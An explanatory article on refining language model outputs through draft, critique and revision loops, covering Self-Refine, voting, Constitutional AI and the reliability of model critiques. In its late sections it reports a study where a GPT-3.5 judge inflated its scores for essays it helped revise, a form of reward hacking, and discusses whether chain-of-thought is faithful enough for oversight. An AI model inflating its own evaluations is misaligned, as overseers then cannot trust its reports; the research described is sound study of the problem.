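# Iterative refinement of language model outputs without changing the weights

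## What it means to correct a model's output after it is written

Iterative refinement is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining the model. The model writes a draft, gets feedback on it from a person, a program or a model, and revises it. This cycle can repeat as many times as the user's budget allows.

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process as a map from a prompt to a distribution over possible outputs.

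The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that fix those probabilities. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context is the text the model is given to work from: the instructions, the question, and any earlier drafts and comments. Since the weights stay the same from one call to the next, a second attempt can differ from the first only because the context has changed or because of chance.

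The program usually samples each token, drawing it at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token.

### Before, during or after

Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024) survey correction methods in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* and classify them by whether the feedback acts during training, during generation or after generation.

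Training-time correction changes the weights. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher on the second model. If the raters keep marking down insulting replies, the language model produces fewer of them for all users. Pan and colleagues treat training-time correction as the ideal, but it takes a lot of computation and requires access to the weights, which the owners of closed models do not give.

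Generation-time correction acts on an output that is still incomplete. While a model writes a ten-line proof, a critic can score each line as it appears and abandon the attempt if the third line does not follow. The critic has to score fragments, which is manageable for a proof but much harder for a summary, where a missing point may appear in the next sentence.

Post-hoc correction starts after the model has written a complete draft. For example, a model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model receives the error message with a request to fix the program. This doesn't require access to the weights, and the feedback can range from a one-line diagnosis to general advice about style.

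These choices differ in how long a correction lasts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that step 3 of a solution contains an error and should divide by 2, not 4. Placed in the context, that comment changes one answer but leaves the model unchanged for the next task. Feedback that developers turn into training data affects every later answer. A coding agent may use test failures to repair its current patch, and developers may later train a new version on the log of successes and failures. A team that relies on post-hoc correction alone should expect the model to repeat the same mistake in later tasks, unless the team saves the correction and adds it to the context.

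### Writer, critic and reviser

Pan and colleagues describe correction as a process with three components, each of which can be written as a function. Let *x* be the task, *y* the draft, *f* the feedback and *y′* the revision.

- The writer takes the task and returns a draft: W(*x*) = *y*.
- The critic takes the task and the draft and returns feedback: C(*x*, *y*) = *f*.
- The reviser takes the task, the draft and the feedback and returns a new draft: R(*x*, *y*, *f*) = *y′*.

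One round applies C and then R, and the next round starts from *y′*. With sampling switched on, each function returns a random draw, so running the same round twice may give different revisions.

An arithmetic problem from Welleck and colleagues can illustrate the draft, the critique and the revision. Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dogs, and the model must write a program that computes how many hours she spends in 30 days. The draft multiplies 20 by 2 and then by 30, and prints 1,200. A critic could point out that this figure is in minutes. The reviser adds a division by 60, and the program prints 20. In the experiment, the reviser made this fix without a critique. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call revision without a critic direct refinement in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

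The reviser in that experiment was a separate model trained for the job. Machine translation researchers have long built such "automatic post-editing" systems to fix another system's errors, and Welleck and colleagues extended the practice to other kinds of text. They collected many outputs for each task, paired worse ones with similar but better ones, and trained the corrector to turn each worse output into its better match. Their corrector had 1.3 billion parameters and could also work on drafts from much larger models. But the method needed training examples and a numerical measure of quality for every new kind of task.

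In 2023 two methods, Self-Refine and RCI, replaced the trained corrector with prompts, so one general-purpose model drafted, criticised and rewrote its own output. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, lists both among the early loops of this type and treats training a model to correct itself as a separate approach.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of weights as generator, critic and corrector, with a different prompt for each role. The critic must report when it finds no error, so that the corrector can leave the solution unchanged. This design needs no separate critic or corrector model, but any gap in knowledge that damaged the draft is still there when the same model critiques it, so the critic may miss the error.

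### What the feedback carries

Feedback may be a score or a written comment. A program can easily use a score to rank several drafts or to end the loop at a threshold, but as Pan and colleagues note, a score is a poor guide to repair. A score of 0 for the grooming program shows only that something is wrong, while a comment about minutes and hours points to the line that needs changing.

The source of the feedback matters more than its form. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as revision in which the model uses only its own judgement. In *ThinkTwice* (2026), for example, the second prompt consists of the original problem, the model's earlier answer and a general instruction to refine that answer, with no indication of whether it was right.

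External feedback, such as a failed test, a retrieved document or a person's comment, can expose an error that the model could not recognise alone. It also makes it harder to measure whether revision itself helps. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some systems consult a search engine only when correcting, although they could have done so before writing. An improvement in such a system may come from the search rather than the revision.

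Oracle feedback uses the known correct answer. Researchers have that answer in experiments because their test problems come with answer keys. It is seldom available in real use, and Huang and colleagues note that someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

A study can use an oracle without making this obvious, through its rule for when to stop. If the loop leaves every correct draft untouched, accuracy can rise but not fall. Results from Welleck and colleagues show the size of this effect on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The original generator solved 8.6% of them. Applying the corrector to every draft raised this to 21.3%, and applying it only to drafts known to be wrong raised it to 24.2%. The corrector treated the wrong drafts identically in both conditions, so the gap of about three percentage points consists of right answers that it spoiled,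 about a third of all those the generator had produced.

### Voting as a rival use of the same computation

Every round of refinement costs further calls to the model, and there is a simpler way to spend them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled several independent solutions to the same problem and took the most common final answer. If the answers are *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method returns the value of *a* that maximises the count

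Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*),

where 1(·) equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. If two of three solutions end in $18 and the other ends elsewhere, the method returns $18. No solution draws on any other and nobody revises anything, which is why Kamoi and colleagues class self-consistency as a baseline for self-correction and not as a form of it.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) justifies the vote by explaining that many valid lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. With 40 samples per question, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays, where no single version would be the most common.

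Self-consistency is therefore the baseline a refinement loop should beat. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls: one draft, three critiques and three rewrites. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) argues that the fair comparison is with a vote over seven independent attempts, and reports that Self-Refine loses to repeated sampling with the same number of tokens in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that refinement wins by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at matched budgets for a 30-billion-parameter model on difficult science questions. Both results may be right, since they come from different models.

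Bilal and colleagues combine the methods by refining each of eight solutions through four rounds before the vote. Their smallest model scored 58.0% on a standard mathematics test, up from 29.4% with a plain vote over eight samples. But each refined solution takes 13 model calls, so the combined method uses 104 calls while the plain vote uses 8. The gain therefore does not show that refinement is the better use of computation.

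Voting also seems to be losing some of its value. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that on modern models the gains level off early and sometimes reverse as samples are added. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models that reason at length before answering are wrong less often, but their wrong answers agree with each other more, and a vote cannot remove an error that most of the samples share. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that newer models generally gain less from parallel attempts, measured by whether any attempt succeeds. Matching a vote is therefore a weaker result for a refinement loop than it would have been in 2022.

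### Re-checking inside a single answer

Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before giving a final answer. That working often contains what looks like a refinement loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this arose in one family of models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, rewarded a model for correct final answers and for keeping its working in a marked section, but set no rules for the reasoning itself. During training, the model began to verify steps and try alternatives. In one example, it stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "wait" repeatedly, and goes back over the steps.

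An explicit loop makes separate calls to a model, each with a context that someone has assembled, and it can stop between calls to run a test or ask a person. A model that re-checks its work inside an answer does so in one continuous stretch of text and determines when to stop. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "internal" scaling, which needs no outside prompts and no coordination of several calls. The model learns to re-check its work during training. The two methods can be combined, since each call in an explicit loop may go to a reasoning model that re-checks its own work.

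*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models rarely correct a candidate answer later in the same reasoning. The study collected 3,427 answers from each of eight models on mathematics problems, used another model to find each point where a candidate answer appeared, and compared each candidate with the next. In over 90% of cases the further reasoning confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong, and in most models it turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time. Everything after the first candidate took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison doesn't include mistakes that a model caught before its first candidate answer.

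*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found much the same in two open models, whose checks after an answer mostly repeated the earlier reasoning. Its researchers also took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the text off after the error, and asked the model to explain what had caused it and what to do differently. The model then corrected some of the answers. Changing the context can therefore lead a model to make corrections it did not make unprompted, even though its weights are the same.

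### Why was the first answer wrong?

When a model repairs its program after a failed test, the improvement is easy to explain because the test result adds information that was missing from the context. Intrinsic self-correction adds no such information. If a model can correct its answer unaided, Huang and colleagues ask, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?"

For some tasks, recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. A model asked to list politicians born in New York has to recall the names, but a critic can take them one at a time and check where each was born. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that few tasks are like this.

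Another reply blames chance. Bilal and colleagues use a model in which the system favours the right answer with probability λ, but a slip replaces the favoured answer with one of the other *k* − 1 options with probability *h*. The first answer is then right with probability

λ(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − λ)/(*k* − 1).

With λ = 0.8, *h* = 0.1 and five options, this comes to 0.725, so a second look could recover up to 7.5 percentage points. They argue that voting cannot recover this loss because every sample runs the same risk. That seems too strong, since independent slips will usually be outvoted. The calculation is a reason to take a second look, but hardly a reason to prefer revision to voting.

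Huang and colleagues suggest that if a model is well trained and the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can give. Asking it to look again then adds words to the context but no information about the problem, and those words may lead the model to change a correct answer.

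## The loop step by step

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example of a loop in which a model criticises and revises its own work. The loop uses three prompts.

### The algorithm

The three prompts consist mainly of examples, and the model continues the pattern it finds in them.

- The generation prompt, *p*₁, contains tasks and finished outputs.
- The feedback prompt, *p*₂, contains tasks, outputs and comments on those outputs.
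- The refinement prompt, *p*₃, contains tasks, outputs, comments and improved outputs.

Let M be the model, *x* the task, *y*ₜ the draft after *t* rounds and *f*ₜ the feedback on that draft. The sign ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. Three equations then define the draft, the feedback and the revision:

(1) *y*₀ = M(*p*₁ ‖ *x*)

(2) *f*ₜ = M(*p*₂ ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ)

(3) *y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*p*₃ ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *f*ₜ)

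The model is the writer in equation 1, the critic in equation 2 and the reviser in equation 3. In practice, Madaan and colleagues replaced equation 3 with a longer version that keeps every earlier draft and comment:

(4) *y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*p*₃ ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *f*₀ ‖ … ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *f*ₜ)

This history stays in the context so that the model does not repeat its errors. Under equation 2, the critic receives only the task and the latest draft.

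The program that runs the loop works as follows:

1. Write the first draft with equation 1.
2. Write feedback on the current draft with equation 2.
3. Check the stop condition. If it holds, return the current draft.
4. Otherwise, revise the draft with equation 4 and go back to step 2.

Since the check comes after the feedback, even a first draft that passes requires two calls. The rounds must run one after another because each revision depends on the previous draft. Zhang and colleagues call this sequential scaling, in contrast to parallel methods such as voting, where a program can request all the samples at once.

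The stop condition can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a score or a statement that nothing needs changing. Madaan and colleagues chose it separately for each task. When the task was to turn a hostile review into a friendly one, for instance, the loop ran until the review reached the target sentiment. They set a general limit of four iterations, which seems to include the first draft, since their scores cover one draft and three revisions.

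A stop signal from the critic is only as reliable as the critic. In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran Self-Refine on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, and the loop usually ended at the first draft. On HLE-Verified, a corrected set of expert-level exam questions, the model scored 48% in a single attempt, 53% with Self-Refine, and 58% when the loop had to run to its limit. On a set of visual puzzles, the extra rounds made almost no difference. The version without early stopping also used a different critic prompt, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole gain on the exam questions.

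### One round on a small program

Madaan and colleagues illustrate a round with a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The first draft sets a running total to zero, adds each number to it in turn and returns the result. For N = 100, it correctly returns 5,050.

The model then receives its own program with the feedback prompt. Its feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 would be better. The formula works because the numbers form 50 pairs that each sum to 101, such as 1 and 100 or 2 and 99.

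The program, the comment and the refinement prompt go back to the model, which replaces the loop with a single line that computes the formula. The new version also returns 5,050. For N = 1,000,000 the draft needs about a million additions, while the revision needs one addition, one multiplication and one division.

Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to be specific and actionable. Specific feedback identifies the part of the output that needs to change, here the loop. Actionable feedback contains a step that would probably improve the output, here using the formula. "The loop is slow" is specific but not actionable, because the reviser still has to work out a remedy. "Improve the efficiency of the code", which Madaan and colleagues give as an example of generic feedback, doesn't identify a fault or a remedy.

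The revision also changes the result for some negative numbers, which the feedback didn't cover. Given −3, the draft returns 0 because there are no numbers to go through, while the formula returns 3. This hardly counts as an error, since negative numbers are outside the task. But in a larger program, a change like this could break other code, and a critic looking only for slow code could easily miss it.

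### The results of 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. All three models are now far behind the best ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern across tasks is still useful. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Task | Measure | First draft | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a conversation | Share of comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
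| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Share of comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Invent an acronym for a title | Share of comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Make a program easier to read | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Make a program faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Write a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
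| Solve grade-school mathematics problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

In the first three rows, a language model picked the better of the two outputs. The two figures in each of those rows are therefore shares of the same comparisons, and any remainder is ties. For conversation, the figures add up to 100. The refined reply won about three in four comparisons, and the 49-point "gain" is its margin over the first draft. When people compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 replies, they preferred the refined one in 54, the original in 16 and neither in 30. Excluding ties, this result is similar.

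The paper's best-known figure, an average improvement of about 20 points, combines these margins with ordinary gains in accuracy, so it does not mean that accuracy rose by 20 points. Weak first prompts also inflated some of the gains. In the conversation task, the generation prompt includes "That's just the way it is" as an example reply for the model to imitate, but the feedback prompt marks the same reply as poor, scoring it 17 out of 30.

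GPT-4 tripled its score on the sentence-writing task, which has an objective measure. The task suits the loop well because a writer who has to fit in 25 concepts will probably leave some out, and a critic can find the missing ones by comparing the sentence with the list. Many different sentences would be acceptable, so the reviser has many ways to add the missing concepts.

In mathematics, a critic has to follow the reasoning to find the step that fails, and a wrong solution can look as orderly as a right one. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although 25.2% of its first drafts were wrong. Even if every draft it criticised was wrong, it approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. Its score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. GPT-4 also gained 0.2 points, though it had less room to improve.

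Madaan and colleagues also ran the mathematics task with oracle feedback, using the answer key to send only wrong drafts for revision. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, from 74.8% to 76.2% for ChatGPT and from 92.9% to 93.8% for GPT-4, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Detecting that an answer is wrong is therefore only part of the difficulty, because the model still has to find the mistake and fix it.

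A manual review of 35 failed refinements in programming and mathematics also found that faulty feedback caused most of the failures. The feedback misplaced the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. The feedback was also partly wrong in a third of 35 successful refinements, so the reviser sometimes succeeded despite flawed feedback.

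### What the feedback and the extra rounds add

Madaan and colleagues ran three versions of the loop to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of rewriting. One used specific, actionable feedback, one used generic feedback, and one asked for a revision with no feedback.

| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster programs, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
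| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback scored highest in every row, but its lead over generic feedback was large only for sentiment reversal. In that task, a useful comment quotes the phrases that still have the wrong tone, and the reviser can replace them one at a time. The 1.5-point lead for faster programs is well within the margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

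ChatGPT's first drafts sped up 23.9% of the programs. Rewriting without feedback raised this to 24.8%, and rewriting with specific feedback raised it to 27.5%. Feedback made a larger difference in a second experiment on the same task. Direct generation improved 9.7% of programs, two rounds without feedback improved 10.4%, and two rounds with feedback improved 15.6%. In both experiments, most of the gain came from the feedback.

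The gains also shrink as the rounds go on for two of the three tasks with published scores for each round. The scores are averages over the three models.

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster programs | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentences with given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |

The first round produced about three-quarters of the total gain on the task of making programs faster and just over half on the sentence task, where the next two rounds were still worth running. Scores for sentiment reversal rose slowly and fairly evenly, even though Madaan and colleagues list it among the tasks where most of the improvement comes early. They published a curve for mathematics too, but they used the answer key to decide when to continue the loop.

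Newer models also make most of their changes early. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 machine learning abstracts ten times each. It did most of the editing in the first few rounds, and its edits then shrank roughly exponentially until only small changes of wording remained. Small edits show only that the model tends to leave the text as it is, so a loop that stops when edits become small could still leave a factual error in place, even after ten rounds. Stopping rules based on measured rates of correction and damage address that problem more directly.

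### Choices within a round

The loop can include a step that asks for written feedback before each revision. Skipping this step saves one call per round, but the model then has to identify the problems itself as it revises. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision with and without feedback on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if it met them all. GPT-5 passed 27.5% of the problems at the first attempt and 29.1% by the fifth when it revised without feedback. It reached 79.0% when each new request listed the items it had missed.

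That gap overstates what the model's own written feedback would add. The researchers based most of the checklists on reference answers, so the feedback revealed what a good answer should contain. In another version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the checklist as its standard for revising, and its score rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. Builders who can write the criteria in advance should therefore put them in the prompt. An incomplete list is riskier, because models that received feedback on only half of the items fixed those and mostly failed to fix the rest.

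*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one round of direct revision with one round of Self-Refine on five reasoning tasks, including number puzzles, chess problems and competition mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | First draft | Direct revision | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 29 | 36 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 72 | 70 |
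| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 63 | 61 |

For the two general-purpose models, written feedback worked better than direct revision, though only GPT-4o improved on its first draft. For the two reasoning models, both methods lowered accuracy, and written feedback lowered it more. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1 on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. Self-Refine cut its accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0%, because the model replaced about 45% of its correct first answers with wrong ones. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and some of their tests had only 30 problems, so the smaller differences mean little, but these limitations are less likely to explain a 33-point drop.

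Their rival method uses the extra call to have the model restate the task instead of writing a critique. The restatement covers the given values, the constraints, a more general version of the problem and a form suitable for programming. The model then solves the problem again with the restatement in the context. GPT-4o's score rose from 34% to 51% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%. The first prompts were a few sentences long and the restatement prompt was much more detailed, so better instructions may explain part of the gain. Including those instructions in the first prompt would be worth trying before adding a second round.

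The writer and the critic can also be different models. Madaan and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could write first drafts but often failed to produce usable feedback or follow it. When ChatGPT gave the feedback and made the revisions instead, math accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the same problems on its own. If the stronger model is available for every problem, asking it directly is cheaper and more accurate.

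Passing on the full history, as in equation 4, helps the reviser avoid repeating old mistakes but makes the context longer every round. If a draft and its feedback take up *L* tokens together, the reviser reads *L* tokens of history in the first round, 2*L* in the second and so on, for a total of *L* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2 over *T* rounds. Four rounds come to 10*L*, compared with 4*L* if the program passes on only the latest draft and comment. With the shorter context, however, the reviser may undo an earlier repair because the comment that led to it is gone.

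The history can also affect the critic. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge to edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. The study varied whether each role received one or three earlier rounds, and had people score the essays by the same rubric. When both roles had the same history, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the gap was wider with three rounds of history than with one. When the histories differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed less of the problem. Giving the history to the reviser and only the latest draft to the critic, as in equations 2 and 4, therefore seems sensible.

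When the loop ends, the program can return the last draft or the highest-scoring one. In its main description, Self-Refine returns the last, which is reasonable if quality rises steadily. But quality sometimes falls from one draft to the next. In one acronym task, four successive drafts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, so a loop that stopped at the third and returned it would have discarded a better one. Madaan and colleagues therefore chose the highest-scoring draft for acronyms and conversation.

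If the program returns the draft with the highest score, the result depends on how accurate the scores are. If the judge scores more generously each round, as GPT-3.5 did with the essays, the program will favour later drafts whether or not they are better. Scores also contain chance errors, and the highest score is more likely than the others to have been raised by one. In the conversation task, the selection excluded the first draft, so the program could not return it even when every revision was worse.

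Some loops score several qualities separately, which gives the reviser more information than one overall score. Madaan and colleagues had the model give each conversational reply up to three points on each of ten qualities. One reply about table tennis received full marks for relevance and safety but one point each for being informative, interesting and helpful, which showed the reviser what the reply lacked. Separate scores can also reveal trade-offs, such as when an acronym becomes easier to pronounce but loses its connection to the title.

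Adding the scores together hides the trade-off again, and it gives every quality equal weight unless the builder sets different weights. Some scores may also be much less reliable than others. Pan, He and colleagues scored essays on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, and style. With GPT-3.5, human raters clearly agreed with the judge only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other three qualities, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in later rounds. A rising total could therefore come from qualities that the judge was scoring inaccurately.

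The program should also add up the scores itself. One example in Self-Refine's acronym prompt has scores of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 2, with a total of 20 instead of 21. A model that imitates such examples may get its own totals wrong, and when two drafts are close, an error of one point can change which one the loop returns.

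## What written feedback offers: flexibility and a readable record

Pan and colleagues describe post-hoc correction as flexible and say that written feedback makes the process "more transparent and explainable". The flexibility is easy to show, but the process is explainable only if the comments are true and led to the changes that followed.

### What a builder can change without training

All exchanges between the writer, critic and reviser are text, so the loop works with a model available only through an online interface. A builder can also move the loop to a newer model without retraining anything, though the prompts may need adjusting.

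The standard for a good answer is also written as text. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers against 16 written principles. One critique prompt asks for ways in which the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". To focus on one kind of harm, a researcher can rewrite that prompt and run the loop again. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, a new aim usually means collecting new labels from people, and a typical project uses tens of thousands of labels.

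Editing the standard doesn't always change the result. Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for each round, and drawing from a larger set of principles didn't clearly affect how harmless the revised answers were.

A builder can also replace the critic and keep the writer, as *ToolRM* (2025) did. A small open model wrote calls to software tools, a critic commented on them, and the model then edited its calls. A critic trained for the job raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points over using no critic, but by only 2.0 points over using the same critic before that training, so most of the gain came from having a critic at all. Training also cut the critic's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111, so it took much less computation to run.

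A critic that works well with one reviser may be less useful to another. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore evaluates each critic with a particular reviser, checking whether that reviser uses the feedback and improves the quality it addresses. The same checks are needed when replacing a critic, because a comment that looks sensible to a person can still lead to a poor revision.

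### What the loop costs

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with false statements by models in industrial use, has the model write a draft, name exactly three flaws and revise. Each round takes three calls instead of the one needed for a plain answer. The calls run one after another, so the user waits about three times as long if each call takes the same time. Requiring three flaws prevents the model from just approving its draft, but if the draft has only one flaw, the model still has to come up with two more criticisms.

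Every task also needs two extra calls, so a thousand tasks need two thousand. The model's first drafts don't improve from one task to the next, because its weights don't change.

Bai and colleagues avoided having to critique and revise every new answer by training a model on the results. They took 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and produced four critiques and four revisions for each, almost 1.5 million texts in total. They then fine-tuned a model on the revised answers, meaning they continued its training on those examples. The fine-tuned model can give a less harmful answer in a single call. The method as a whole is therefore training-time correction, and only the critique and revision step is a loop with fixed weights.

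Saving the critiques can carry lessons over to later tasks with less computation. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), a critic receives the correct answer and writes an explanation of the case and a more general lesson for similar questions. Later prompts can include these notes, though this makes the context longer. The notes can also be wrong. Critics sometimes stuck with their own wrong answer even after seeing the correct one, so the system makes them restate the correct answer before they explain anything.

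### From a readable critique to an explanation

A log of drafts, critiques and revisions lets a person follow the loop step by step. But a critique explains a revision only if it is true and caused the change. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the reasoning that models write before they answer. They argue that seeing this reasoning is no evidence that it is accurate or complete, and they want separate evidence that it reflects the model's internal computation and that a reader can use it to catch errors.

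The record may also be incomplete. Li and colleagues point out that a provider may release only a summary of a model's reasoning, without the hesitation and backtracking that a reader would need to judge how certain the model was. The builder can log the critique in full because it is an ordinary output, but if the critic is a reasoning model, the reasoning that led to the critique may be hidden.

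The critique step in *Constitutional AI* is an example of a complete record. The researchers added a request for a critique after the model's answer, then a request for a rewrite. The rewritten answer replaced the original, so the loop could run again. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added examples of both to the prompt.

In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gives practical tips. In its first critique, the model objects that the answer helps with a crime. It then revises the answer to advise against theft and suggest food banks, a change the critique reasonably explains. In its next critique, the model calls the new answer "perfect", but it still changes "against the law" to "illegal" and adds a few words about the cost of groceries, and the critique doesn't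 explain either edit.

In its next critique, the model writes that the answer should say theft is illegal, which the answer already did, and should include stronger discouragement, which the revision adds. In the last round, it writes that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children. Nobody had mentioned a child, but the revision drops the legal point, apparently because of this mistaken critique.

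Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking some models to revise without writing a critique first. Small models' revisions were less harmful when they followed a critique. Large models' revisions scored only slightly better with a critique than without one. The scores came from a 52-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on human judgements of harm. They warn that high scores from such models are less reliable, so the slight advantage means little. The request for a revision already lists the kinds of content to remove, which may be enough for a large model.

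Bai and colleagues read critiques from their largest model and found that they "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak reason if the critiques are often inaccurate and a large model can write an equally harmless revision without them.

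### Checking whether a critique is true

Critiques can still be useful to people who can check them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to find as many flaws as possible in a summary. Some worked unaided, and others saw eight critiques written by the model.

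Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those without them, and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone. When a person had planted a hard-to-notice flaw in a summary, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

The people who had written those misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms written with the model's help and 73% of those written without it. By their judgment, the model's help hardly lowered the quality of the criticism, though more than a quarter of it was invalid either way.

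Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. Li and colleagues give an example from computer security. A model analysed a C program and reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. C marks the end of a string with a null character. According to the model, a null character in the middle of the string would make the program underestimate the string's length and reserve too little space for two copies of it.

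The argument is wrong, though plausible, because the functions that copy the string stop at the same null character as the function that measures it. If the measured length is *n*, the program writes two copies of *n* characters and one final null, which fit exactly in the 2*n* + 1 bytes it reserved. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, acted as a jury and all accepted the analysis, even though they had the code and a reference answer. Two human reviewers rejected it.

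The jury often made mistakes like this. It marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect, often choosing "partially correct" instead. When the researchers required it to quote code as evidence, it accepted almost nothing as fully correct. A second expert reviewed one model's analyses using the same material as the jury. The two human reviewers agreed moderately with each other, but the jury agreed only slightly with either. Adding more models to check the critiques may therefore do little to make the record trustworthy.

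Asking for more detail can also make feedback worse. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that longer critiques may contain more invented defects or focus on trivial ones.

### Flaws that never reach the critique

A critique can be true and still leave out the most important problem. Saunders and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In the detection test, they chose the answer to which the model assigned a lower probability of containing a flaw. In the critique test, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious flaw. If detection leads to better choices, the model's estimate probably depends on something that its critiques leave out.

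Detection did better than critiques on summaries and logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap between detecting problems and stating them stayed about the same as the models became more capable.

The gap does not prove that the model was aware of specific flaws and failed to mention them. Saunders and colleagues note that the estimate could reflect writing style, for instance if the model had learned that certain people tended to write weaker summaries. In the critique test, a person also filtered out invalid critiques, which may explain how critiques could do better than detection on some tasks.

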